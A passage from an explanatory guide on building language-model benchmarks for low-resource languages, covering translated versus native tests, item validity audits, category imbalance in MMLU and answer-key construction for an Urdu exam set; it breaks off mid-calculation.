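# Building Capability Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages: Sample Sizes, Category Balance and Recurring Validity Problems

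## What these tests are and what their scores are used to claim

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to measure what a language model can do. The score developers publish is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. English has many such benchmarks, but developers working in Somali or Yorùbá often have to build their own. They must also decide what a score means, since a model can miss a question because it lacks knowledge of the language, the subject or the country the question is about.

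### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few datasets, however many people speak it. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tallies two large collections of web text and finds roughly 35 trillion words of English, but under two billion each of Irish and Maltese, both official languages of the European Union. That is more than 17,000 words of English for every word of Irish.

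A language's number of speakers only partly explains how many digital resources it has. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares Dutch, which has about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, with Somali, which has about 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counts the models available for each language on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, and finds that speaker numbers explain only about 30% of the variation. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with some 31 million.

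Researchers do not agree on which languages count as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviews 150 papers on such languages. The definitions in those papers range over text, labelled data, software tools, money, the number of speakers or trained linguists, and how much say a community has in what gets built. A language can also be short of labelled data but not of text. Persian accounted for 0.70% of the pages in a July 2026 web crawl, slightly more than Arabic, yet *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) classes it as short of annotation, meaning text that people have labelled for training or testing.

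A low text count can mislead too. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, fewer than Yorùbá, Hausa or Igbo. But it grew out of English, and Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) found in *NaijaFacts* that models lost less accuracy in Pidgin than in any of the other three. Text counts don't show how well a model handles a language, which is one reason to build a test.

### Items, keys and chance

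An item is one test question with its answer options and its correct answer. The key is the answer that the test's makers recorded as correct, and the wrong options are distractors. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the English test MMLU, includes an example item on how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the key is 76. The option 75 is a good distractor because anyone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends will get it. The options 22 and 23 are poor distractors because hardly anyone who has understood the question would pick them.

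Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. A guess on an item with *k* options is right with probability 1/*k*, so chance level is 25% when every item has four options and 20% when every item has five. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives these figures for the English tests OpenbookQA and CommonsenseQA, respectively. If half of a test's items have four options and half have five, its chance level is 22.5%. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) avoided mixing option counts in the subsets of *INCLUDE*, a collection of exam questions in 44 languages, that they use to compare models. They left out items with fewer than four options and deleted surplus options from items with more.

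A multiple-choice score can be corrected for guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share *s* of four-option items and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/4. In the 2020 paper, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did best of the GPT-3 sizes, with 43.9% accuracy on MMLU, so its *s* would be about 25%.

The formula is crude because a lot of guessing isn't blind. Someone who can rule out 22 and 23 in the counting item and guesses between the remaining two options will be right half the time without knowing the answer. Weak distractors raise scores in this way, and published chance levels don't account for it.

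Some question-answering tests require free-text answers instead of offering options. Guessing then earns close to nothing, but a person or model has to judge whether each answer matches the key. NaijaFacts, a set of 100 questions mostly about Nigeria's official statistics, uses this format, with the model Claude Opus 5 as the judge. A score of 25% on it indicates some real knowledge, whereas random guessing would score about 25% on a four-option test.

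### MMLU

Many later tests copy or translate MMLU. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free material on the web, much of it practice questions for American exams such as the Graduate Record Examination and the US Medical Licensing Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as worked examples to show a model before the real question, and another 1,540 for tuning. The rest form the test set, which has at least 100 questions per subject.

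"At least 100" covers a wide spread. EvalScope's *MMLU*, a documentation page for a software package that runs such tests, lists 14,042 test items by subject:

| Subject | Test items | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 10.9% |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 6.4% |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 5.6% |
| Professional psychology | 612 | 4.4% |
| High school psychology | 545 | 3.9% |
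| Ten smallest subjects together | 1,000 | 7.1% |

Five of the 57 subjects hold 31% of the items. The ten smallest, which include college mathematics and medical genetics, have 100 items each, fewer in total than law alone. These sizes probably reflect how much practice material the students could find. An item-weighted score, which is accuracy over all the items, gives law fifteen times the weight of college mathematics, which nobody seems to have intended. An equal-category score, which is the mean of the 57 subject accuracies, gives each subject the same weight, under 2%.

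Some of the test's 14,042 items also repeat the same question text. Merging them leaves 13,937 distinct items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU*, a page of model results on the test.

For anyone working in another language, the source of the questions matters more. Two of MMLU's 57 subjects are US history and US foreign policy, and the professional medicine items come from practice material for the American licensing exam. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) describes machine translation of MMLU into dozens of languages as routine, and the translations keep all of this American content.

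### Three claims, one percentage

Suppose a developer reports that a model scores 62% on a multiple-choice test in Yorùbá. Readers may conclude that the model understands Yorùbá (the language claim), that a Yorùbá-speaking pupil or nurse could use it for schoolwork or professional questions (the subject claim), or that it knows something about Nigeria (the place claim). Each claim requires different test items.

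| Claim | Items that would test it | Example item (in Yorùbá) |
|---|---|---|
| Language: the model understands the language | Reading comprehension, where a passage supplies the answer | A short notice explains that the market has moved from Thursday to Saturday. Which day is market day now? |
| Subject: the model can use school or professional knowledge through the language | Exam questions whose answer is the same in every country | Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar? |
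| Place: the model knows the region where people speak the language | Local items, which need knowledge of a particular country, region or culture | What was Nigeria's total fertility rate in 2023? |

The fertility question comes from NaijaFacts. The other two are illustrations.

Every item in the table requires some Yorùbá, so a wrong answer is hard to interpret. A model that misses the question about plants may not know the biology or may have misread the sentence. Reading-comprehension items come closest to testing only the language, because the passage contains the information needed to answer. For this reason, Thellmann and colleagues use Belebele, a reading test that exists in 122 language variants, to measure how well a model handles each language.

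Another way to separate the causes is to ask for the same fact in several languages. Afolabi and colleagues do this for Nigeria's statistics in English, Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. If a model gives the right fertility rate in English and a wrong one in Yorùbá, the language caused the error. If it is wrong in all five, it more likely never learned the figure. They also ask the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, checking the answers against each country's official statistics, which guards against the possibility that fertility rates are hard to remember for any country. Each question then has fifteen combinations of country and language, which takes much more work than a single list of items in Yorùbá.

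The subject claim and the place claim are hard to separate. Romanou and colleagues sorted their exam questions by how much they depend on a region. About 34% needed no regional knowledge, as in mathematics or physics. About 19% concerned local laws, licences or procedures, and 16% concerned culture or history. The remaining 30% or so might depend on the region. Business practice is one example, because the theory is common to many countries but the customs are not. They labelled whole exams because labelling each of nearly 200,000 questions would have cost too much, so a mathematics question in a driving test would count as regional.

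Thellmann and colleagues had three professional annotators judge whether individual questions in five Nordic and Baltic languages needed culture-specific knowledge. All three agreed on 91% of the Estonian items but only 65% of the Norwegian ones. The published share of culture-specific items in a test therefore depends partly on who labelled them.

### Validity

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Icelandic tests, uses the definition of validity from psychological testing, which is whether an instrument measures what its makers intend it to measure. When a test's score serves several purposes, a more useful definition is how far the evidence supports each claim drawn from the score, because the same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

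Swedish is far from a low-resource language, but it gives a clear example of how tests in the same language can rank models differently. Thellmann and colleagues ran 29 models on a machine-translated Swedish MMLU and on two tests originally written in Swedish. Skolprov has 545 multiple-choice items from the university entrance exam and from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists. SwedishFacts has 1,292 questions about Swedish people and events. The rankings on the translated test and Skolprov agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. This means the two tests put about 19 in 20 pairs of models in the same order. With SwedishFacts in place of Skolprov, tau was 0.51, or about three in four pairs.

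Some of this agreement is expected, since strong models tend to do well on everything. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether the translated score helped predict a model's scores on tests originally written in Swedish, after accounting for the model's size and its Belebele result. It did for Skolprov, but they detected no significant improvement in prediction for SwedishFacts.

A developer who uses translated MMLU to choose between two models can therefore reasonably expect the higher-scoring one to do better on Swedish exams, which is a subject claim. It is unclear whether that model also knows more about Sweden. SwedishFacts is the only test in the study without answer options, so its weak link to translated MMLU might come from its format as well as its content.

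Adding items would not fix this. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which is the typical size of the error from sampling only some of the possible questions, but it still measures only what its items cover. A model's score on ten thousand translated items about American law would be very precise, but it would show almost nothing about the model's knowledge of Sweden.

### The steps of building a test, and how each goes wrong

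1. Choose the claim. Builders often start from whatever exams are online and decide afterwards what the score shows.
2. Find the questions, by translating an existing test or by collecting or writing native ones. Translations go wrong in ways that spoil the item: Ingimundarson and colleagues found an Icelandic answer option that named the bird where the key should have been the country Turkey.
3. Check the questions and keys with people who speak the language. Without that check, items survive that refer to a missing picture or have the wrong answer as the key.
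4. Decide how many items the test needs. With too few, a lucky run looks like a better model.
5. Set the mix of categories. If the builder leaves it to chance, one large subject can steer the total, as law does in MMLU.
6. Measure how people do on the same items. The figure means little unless the builder describes the people: for MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.5% for online crowd workers and an estimate, partly guesswork, of 89.8% for experts.
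7. Run the models. Small choices in the set-up can move the score a long way. In INCLUDE, the model Aya-expanse-8B scored 37.2% with instructions in the language of the question and 46.0% with instructions in English, on the same items.

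## Translating an existing English test

Many benchmarks for low-resource languages began as English ones. The questions and answer keys already exist, so the builder only has to translate them. The translation must preserve each item's meaning, keep exactly one right answer and add no hints about which option is correct.

### What translation saves, and where it fails

A funded project can afford professional translation. For *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues paid a firm $11,232 to translate three medical sections of MMLU into eight African languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Bambara. The sections have 688 questions in total, so each question cost about two dollars per language. The work took 15 days. At that rate, translating the whole MMLU test set of 14,042 questions into one language would cost a little under $30,000.

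Machine translation costs far less than human translation, so one project can translate a full test into many languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2025) provides the complete MMLU test set in 42 languages, almost 590,000 items in all. A translated test also gives a model the same items in every language. If a model scores 80% in English and 60% in Swahili, the gap can't be due to harder subject matter, though it could be due to bad translation.

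Translated tests can't support some claims, because translation adds no content. A Yorùbá version of MMLU, for example, will have no question about Nigeria's fertility rate. Translation also fails when a test depends on a feature that the target language lacks. Ingimundarson and colleagues describe this problem in GAMBIT+, a test of gender bias that needs pairs of sentences differing only in the gender of an occupation. Italian has *il professore* and *la professoressa*, but Icelandic has a single word for professor. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which produced the translations, put the Icelandic for "Sir" and "Mrs" before this word, though Icelanders rarely use these titles. For other occupations, it invented feminine forms.

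The remaining obstacle is a shortage of people who read both languages well. A team without such a reader can't tell whether its translation is good.

### From the English item to a checked translation

The first step is to check the English text, because some items contain mistakes that a translator will carry over. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found an English science question that said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation kept the error.

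At this stage the builder also decides which subjects are worth translating. Annotators working with Singh and colleagues judged whether a sample of English MMLU items needed cultural or regional knowledge. They found that only 30 of 950 items (about 3%) in science, technology and mathematics did, compared with 68% of those in the humanities. A builder who wants to make claims about subject knowledge can keep the physics and leave out the American law, though this makes the test narrower.

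The question and its options should then be translated together. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) traces common faults in existing translations to software that translated them separately, so that word endings in the options no longer agreed with the question. In one of the paper's methods, a language model produces several translations of an item, ranks them and corrects the top-ranked one. The ranking depends partly on the order in which the model reads the candidates, so their positions change between rounds. With five candidates, this takes 11 model calls per item. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the resulting Ukrainian MMLU with the Global-MMLU version and preferred the new text for 8,750 items and the old for 2,016. Ukrainian readers might not share the model's preferences.

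For *KyrgyzLLM-Bench*, Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues (2026) translated four English tests into Kyrgyz twice, once with Claude 4 Sonnet and once with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences between the two versions helped the editors decide what to check. Nineteen students and four supervisors, all native speakers, then corrected the translations by hand (post-editing). One student edited each item and another verified it. The team also translated items back into English to compare them with the originals, and spot-checked 10% of the set.

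Few projects edit every item. For 14 languages in Global-MMLU, Singh and colleagues used MMMLU, a professional translation of MMLU that OpenAI released in 2024. For another 11, volunteers edited Google Translate output, changing about 362 of some 14,000 items per language. The other 16 translations are unedited Google Translate output. Readers of Global-MMLU results therefore need to check the language before deciding how far to trust the text.

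Test builders must also decide what to do with items specific to the source country. ARC, a test made from American school science questions, includes one about why Nevada gets so little rain. Someone building an Icelandic version could drop it or write a similar question about a place that Icelandic pupils study. Letting a machine adapt items is risky. The Icelandic company Miðeind uses a version of ARC in which a model replaced most names with Icelandic ones, and a question about the man who found a way to reduce bacteria in milk now credits Louis Guðmundsson instead of Louis Pasteur. In a Slovenian maths test, a translation changed feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong.

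Alhanai and colleagues checked for a subtler, cultural mismatch in translations of WinoGrande. Each item in this test is a sentence with a gap and two words that might fill it. In one item, two women disagree about whether "Sandstorm" is the greatest song ever written, and the test-taker must choose which of them bought a ticket to a jazz concert. Two evaluators per language judged whether a typical speaker might find each translated sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. For 74.2% of the items, the translation was at least understandable and both evaluators found the sentence typical. Another 20.6% had an adequate translation but failed the cultural check. OpenAI's GPT models did about 3% better on the items that passed.

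The last step is to check the finished set, even if professionals translated it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, reviewed a sample of MMMLU and found major defects in 38 of 144 item versions, counting each language separately. In 23 of those 38, the options no longer matched the English ones. They also left out all of high-school world history because its rows did not line up with the English rows. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, found the same problem in Chinese, where two history items in their sample were entirely different questions from their English counterparts.

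A short script can catch misaligned rows by comparing each answer key with the English one. Another can look for repeated text, such as the Icelandic ARC item that consists of the word for "gases" 399 times, but someone has to read the items to notice that an option's meaning has changed.

### What the Icelandic audit found

Ingimundarson and colleagues wanted to know how many items in the Icelandic tests then in use were sound. Three of them, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, read a random tenth of each of 12 tests, up to 250 items per test and 1,736 in total. Each annotator gave every item one of three labels:

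- OK, for a valid item.
- F, for a flawed item with errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary.
- IC, for an item that is incorrect, severely flawed or obviously a poor machine translation.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The table covers the eight tests that best show how the construction method matters.

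| Test | How its makers produced it | Items read | Alpha | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Machine translation | 250 | 0.22 | No valid items |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 28 | 0.31 | Under 10% valid |
| ARC, version on the EuroEval leaderboard | Machine translation | 112 | 0.39 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 112 | 0.61 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
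| MultiWikiQA | A model wrote questions from Wikipedia | 250 | 0.71 | Under half valid |
| IcelandicQA | A model wrote questions, people corrected them | 200 | 0.54 | Much better than MultiWikiQA, some errors |
| Belebele | Human translation, by its makers' account | 90 | 0.49 | A rather low share valid |
| WinoGrande | Human translation, adapted to Iceland | 109 | 0.54 | No severely flawed items |

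Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both versions of ARC, but one has almost three times the share of valid items, so the instructions and the processing around a model can matter a great deal. MultiWikiQA and IcelandicQA both began as questions that a model wrote from Icelandic Wikipedia pages, and the main difference is that people went through the IcelandicQA questions. Crowd workers had rated the Icelandic text of MultiWikiQA 2.68 out of 3 for fluency, but they were told to ignore whether a question could be answered. One of the fluent questions asks for the parents of a man who does not appear in the passage.

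HellaSwag has the clearest result of the 12 tests, because no annotator accepted any of its 250 items. It also has the lowest agreement, but the annotators disagreed only about whether an item was flawed or severely flawed.

Belebele's makers say that experts in both languages translated it without machine help, but Ingimundarson and colleagues conclude that some translators used machine translation anyway. In one Icelandic item whose options are all meant to be places, the correct answer, Turkey, appears as *kalkúnn* (the bird) instead of *Tyrkland* (the country). A reader of the Icelandic text therefore finds no right answer among the options. A model that knows English might still choose *kalkúnn* by working out the original English option, and it would then score a point for its knowledge of English.

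The figure for MMLU deserves the least weight. The annotators read 28 items from a part of the dataset that holds only 277, far fewer than the test set. If two of the 28 were valid, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 23%, before allowing for the low agreement. That range is low enough to call the translation poor, but too wide to support a comparison with ARC's 20%. The annotators also usually knew which tests came from a machine, which may have made them stricter. They judged only the items and did not measure whether the flaws change which model scores higher.

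### Errors that break an item and phrasing that gives it away

A mistranslation can lower scores by leaving an item with no right answer. Translation can also raise scores if the wording points to the right answer, so that a model doesn't need the knowledge or reasoning the item is meant to test. Because these errors can offset each other, a test that contains both may still produce an average that looks reasonable.

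The examples of translation errors that Thellmann and colleagues collected are of the first kind. A French version of MMLU translates "Wrong", meant as a moral judgment, as *Faux*, which means "false". A Danish science item asks about a shorter time where the English asks about a shorter distance. Models that answered these items correctly in English got them wrong in translation.

One study estimated the effect of translation errors by having language models mark the errors in translations from DeepL, a commercial service. Eight models answered each item in English and in translation. They were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer an item correctly if its translation had at least one marked error, after allowing for whether the same model had solved the English version. Among items that the model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2 found an error in 63%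 of the cases, which would lower a typical score by about 4 points.

The four language models' marking was rough. GPT-5.2 agreed most with the professional translators who annotated a sample, but only at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The other three models scored 0.23 or less.

Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how the eight models would rank if the translations had no errors, and the order barely changed. This is weak evidence that translation errors don't affect rankings. Their formula applies the same penalty for an error to every model, and all the models answered the same items, so it could hardly have produced a different order. A mistranslated option might still affect weak and strong models differently.

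A translation can give away the answer through grammatical gender. Take a WinoGrande item such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big", with "trophy" and "suitcase" as the options. The English grammar fits either option. In French, the adjective has to agree with its noun, so *trop grand*, which is masculine, fits *trophée* but not *valise*. A model can then get the item right from French grammar alone, without any understanding of how suitcases work. If the adjective agrees with the wrong noun, the grammar points to the wrong answer. The translator can avoid both problems by choosing an adjective with one form for both genders, such as *énorme*.

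Yukhymenko and colleagues instruct their translation model to watch for this when translating into eight eastern and southern European languages. Several mid-sized models scored higher on these translations than on earlier ones, by an average of 3.4 points on WinoGrande and 0.9 on MMLU. They take the higher scores as a sign of better translation. But removing wording that gives away the answer should lower scores, so the rise on WinoGrande mixes two effects. Counting the items that give away the answer in the earlier and new translations would strengthen their case.

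Translated questions might also keep subtle traces of English phrasing that help a model trained mostly on English. Lin and colleagues looked for this effect in Chinese MMLU using several methods, but the results were inconclusive.

Three OpenAI models answered the original English questions and versions translated into Chinese and back. They scored 2.2 points higher on the originals, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Leaving out one model whose answers the scoring script often couldn't read reduced the gap to 1.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. Translating the questions twice may also have damaged them, which would produce the same gap.

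They then compared scores on translated MMLU with scores on the Chinese part of INCLUDE, which comes from Chinese exams. The OpenAI models did about equally well on both. DeepSeek's model scored 7.8 points lower on the translated test, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max scored 12.5 points lower. Since the two tests contain different questions, the Chinese models may simply have learned more of what Chinese exams cover.

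In the most direct method, a language model rewrote 119 translated items in more natural Chinese while keeping the content and the options. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on average, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. It rose by 10.3 points on items that at least one of three OpenAI models had missed in Chinese after all three had solved them in English, and fell by 1.5 points on items that those models had always answered correctly. Lin and colleagues read this as a sign that translated phrasing makes some items much harder. The grouping probably explains part of the difference, because the OpenAI models had room to improve on the first group and could only get worse on the second.

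There is no standard way to correct a finished score for either kind of fault. Lin and colleagues take the same view of English traces, and recommend that anyone publishing a translated test state which of these checks they ran.

### Plausible endings in Kyrgyz

Each HellaSwag item gives the start of an everyday event and four endings, and the model has to choose the most plausible one. The wrong endings are deliberately a little odd. Plausibility depends partly on wording, so a translator can keep every fact and still change which ending sounds natural. In the Danish version, an error turned a cleaning action into a feeding one.

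HellaSwag was translated into Kyrgyz with two translation models and then edited by people, but scores still fell sharply. Turatali and colleagues tested 14 open models, which anyone can download. The models averaged 49% accuracy on the English version and 19% on the Kyrgyz one, below the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows results for four of the models, including their scores on a reading test that Kyrgyz speakers wrote from scratch.

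| Model | HellaSwag, English | HellaSwag, Kyrgyz | Native Kyrgyz reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8% | 26.6% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 24.6% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.7% | 0.2% | 58.2% |

Turatali and colleagues attribute the drop to "plausibility shifts". Kyrgyz builds long words out of suffixes, and a story's natural continuation depends on those suffixes to link its clauses. A literal translation loses these links, so the correct ending no longer stands out. The last column of the table supports this explanation, because it shows that these models can read some Kyrgyz.

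Distorted endings explain other results less well. A model that rates all four endings as equally likely should score about 25%, so an average of 0.2% suggests that the scoring software could find almost no usable answers. When the prompt included ten worked examples, the average rose to 24.7%, which is still about chance. On a sample of 100 items, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0% without examples and 62% with them. GPT-5.1 scored 79% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 77% on the same sample without examples, so strong models can still identify the right ending for most of the translated items. All 14 open models also fell to chance on the Kyrgyz version of WinoGrande, which has no endings to distort.

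Translation probably changed which endings sound plausible, but the size of that effect is unknown because formatting problems and small models' weak Kyrgyz also affect the results. Asking Kyrgyz speakers to choose the endings themselves would help separate these causes. If they often disagree with the answer key, the translation is at fault.

### Cultural labels and model rankings

Builders who want to keep a translated MMLU can at least separate the items that depend on culture from the rest. For Global-MMLU, 200 annotators read 2,850 English items, 50 from each of the 57 subjects, and marked whether a correct answer needed cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Singh and colleagues call items that need any of these culturally sensitive and the rest culturally agnostic. The sensitive items made up 28% of the sample and included a question about which statement on voting behaviour in the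 United States is false. Of the sensitive items, 64.5% needed knowledge of North America and 20.4% knowledge of Europe.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on each group and compared the results with the ranking on all the annotated items. They report an average shift of 3.7 positions on the agnostic items and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. Judging by the changes they list for each language, these figures seem to add up the moves of all 14 models rather than give the move of a typical model. In Chinese, for example, 12 models changed rank on the sensitive items, but nine of them moved by only one place and none by more than three.

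Some of the contrast between the groups also comes from their sizes. The agnostic items make up 72% of the full annotated set, so a ranking based on them will resemble the ranking on the whole set. The sensitive group is much smaller, at around 800 items, so its ranks are noisier.

Subject matter also confounds the comparison of accuracy on culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic items. On the full annotated set, models scored higher on the sensitive items, probably because these come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well. On Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller set with 200 items of each kind per language, models scored higher on the agnostic items.

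Later evidence suggests that the split hardly affects rankings. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues ranked 29 models on the sensitive and the agnostic items of translated MMLU in five Nordic and Baltic languages, and the two rankings agreed with a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.94. The labels are still useful for deciding which items to drop. But the sensitive items in MMLU are mostly American, so a good score on them in Estonian is little evidence that a model knows about Estonia.

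### Translated MMLU against native tests

The same study provides the best evidence on whether a translated test can replace a native one. Thellmann and colleagues made seven pairs, each matching translated MMLU with a native test in the same language, and ran the 29 models on both tests in each pair.

Strong models tend to do well on any test, so the researchers also measured how much the translated MMLU score helps predict the native score beyond a model's size and its Belebele result in that language. They fitted one formula that predicts the native score from size and Belebele, and a second that also uses the translated MMLU score. The gain is the additional share of the differences in native scores between models that the second formula explains.

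| Native test | Items | Kendall's tau | Gain | Evidence for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish entrance and licensing exams) | 545 | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian school exams) | 1,614 | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| INCLUDE, Lithuanian part | 534 | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes) | 3,600 | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
| DanishCitizenTest (citizenship and residence exams) | 668 | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
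| INCLUDE, Estonian part | 224 | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts (Swedish people and events) | 1,292 | 0.51 | 0.035 | None detected |

Adding any predictor to a formula like this one raises the explained share a little, even if the predictor is useless, so the 0.035 gain for SwedishFacts may be noise. The 0.024 gain for the Estonian exams is more impressive than it looks, because size and Belebele already explained 95.4% of the differences there and the translated score accounted for about half of the rest.

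Thellmann and colleagues call a gain robust only if it is statistically significant, its confidence interval excludes zero, and it holds when any one of the 17 model families is removed. The Danish result loses significance when the Llama, Qwen or Cohere family is removed, as does the result for the Estonian part of INCLUDE when Qwen is removed. Six of the seven gains remain significant when the formula also includes each model's score on the English originals, so the translated score adds information beyond the English one.

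Translated MMLU helps to predict which models do well on the Norwegian quiz, even though the quiz is full of Norwegian culture and geography. Local content alone therefore does not determine whether a translated test can predict results on a local one.

Results on SwedishFacts are harder to interpret because the test combines local content with free-text answers. About 98% of its items are culturally sensitive. A model that half remembers a Swedish politician can often pick the name from four options, but in SwedishFacts it has to produce the name unaided. MMLU and the other six tests all involve choosing among options, a skill that SwedishFacts doesn't require.

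The Danish citizenship test is a partial comparison because it is almost as local, at 95%, but has answer options. Its gain is tiny and fragile, which suggests that local content matters. Its tau of 0.82 is far above 0.51, which suggests that format may matter too. Separating the effects of content and format would require a multiple-choice version of the Swedish facts or a free-text test with little local content.

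DeepL produced all the translations into the five languages, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. Machine translation works better for these languages than for Bambara or Tsonga, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds where machine translation is poor.

### When a translated score can stand in for a native one

Scores on a translated test can replace scores on a native one for ranking models on multiple-choice questions, provided that both countries teach the subject in much the same way and speakers of the language have confirmed that each item still has one right answer. The percentages themselves should not be used in place of native scores, because translation errors alone may lower them by several points. Testing knowledge of a country, free-text answers or judgments of what sounds natural requires native items.

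For a language unlike the five that Thellmann and colleagues studied, the builder should check that a translated test ranks models much as native questions do before relying on it. The check takes a few hundred native questions and a couple of dozen models of different sizes and families, all of which answer both sets. The translated test can be used to rank models if the two rankings agree about as well as they did for the Swedish exams. If they agree only as well as they did for the Swedish facts, the builder needs a native test and can start it with the questions written for the check.

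## Taking questions from exams, textbooks and native writers, and checking them

Benchmark builders who need questions written originally in the language can collect published exams, ask native speakers to write new items, or have a language model draft items for people to correct. These methods differ in cost, subject coverage, ownership of the text, and the likelihood that models have already been trained on the questions.

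| Source | Main cost | Subjects it favours | Licence problem | Contamination risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published exams and practice books | Extracting the text, and making keys if none exist | School subjects and licensed professions | An exam board, publisher or website may own the questions | High, since many papers are online with their answers |
| New items by native speakers | Writers' and reviewers' time | Whatever the writers know and the texts they start from | Passages may belong to a newspaper or an author | Low before release, but the passages may be online |
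| Model drafts that people correct | Reviewers' time | Facts that the source documents state plainly | The documents' licence and the model company's terms | Low before release, but the drafting model has an advantage |

### Published exams

Exams supply the most questions for the least writing, and exam writers have already thought about distractors. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, extracted 629,343 questions from fifteen years of Taiwan's civil service and licensing exams. About 266,000 were reprints of earlier questions. Removing those and unusable items, such as questions in English, left 255,854 items in 148 subjects.

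Taiwan's Ministry of Examination publishes its exam papers as open data, so builders can reuse them without asking permission. Elsewhere the builder usually has to ask, because exam papers that anyone can download can't always be republished. Turatali and colleagues got the 7,977 items of KyrgyzMMLU, their test of school subjects, from a department of the education ministry. A builder who asks may also be able to get the answer keys.

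A benchmark built from exams covers only what examiners ask. Taiwan's exam papers cover railway engineering and constitutional law but not the metro's rules on drinking water. The supply of papers can also be uneven. In UrduMMLU, an Urdu test made partly from Pakistani school papers, only 16 of the 5,113 science and mathematics items are labelled grade 11 or 12, because the sources had science papers almost only for grades 9 and 10. A high science score on it is therefore evidence about lower-secondary science.

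Official answer keys tend to be reliable. Exam boards reuse questions, so Huang and colleagues could compare the keys given to the same question in different years. Among 31,312 groups of repeated questions, they found conflicting keys in 27. Only two were real contradictions, and most of the others came from missing figures or differences in spacing and punctuation. Questions that volunteers write for practice sites are less reliable. Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues (2025) found in *TUMLU* that around 10% of their Azerbaijani items were invalid or had the wrong key.

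### UrduMMLU: exam papers without keys

Many exam papers come without answers, so the builder has to make the keys. *URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 12,759 of its 26,389 items that came from exam papers. The other 13,630 came from practice websites that publish answers. One model sorted the exam page images and another transcribed the Urdu, with instructions to discard unreadable questions instead of guessing missing words.

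Seventeen annotators, 16 of them native speakers, then answered the exam questions, with two assigned to each question. They could search Google or Wikipedia and aimed to spend 15 to 30 seconds per question. At that pace, two passes over 17,565 questions take roughly 150 to 290 hours of annotator time. Annotators could also mark a question as unsure or flag it as faulty. Tabassum and colleagues kept a question only if both annotators chose the same option and neither had marked or flagged it.

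| Step | Items |
|---|---|
| Entered annotation | 17,565 |
| An annotator flagged a fault | −1,247 |
| An annotator was unsure | −243 |
| Only one annotator responded | −5 |
| Both annotators answered | 16,070 |
| They chose different options | −1,611 |
| They chose the same option | 14,459 |

The observed agreement is 14,459 / 16,070, or about 0.90. Some of that could be luck, since two people who guess at random among four options will agree a quarter of the time. The chance-adjusted figure allows for this:

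adjusted agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.87

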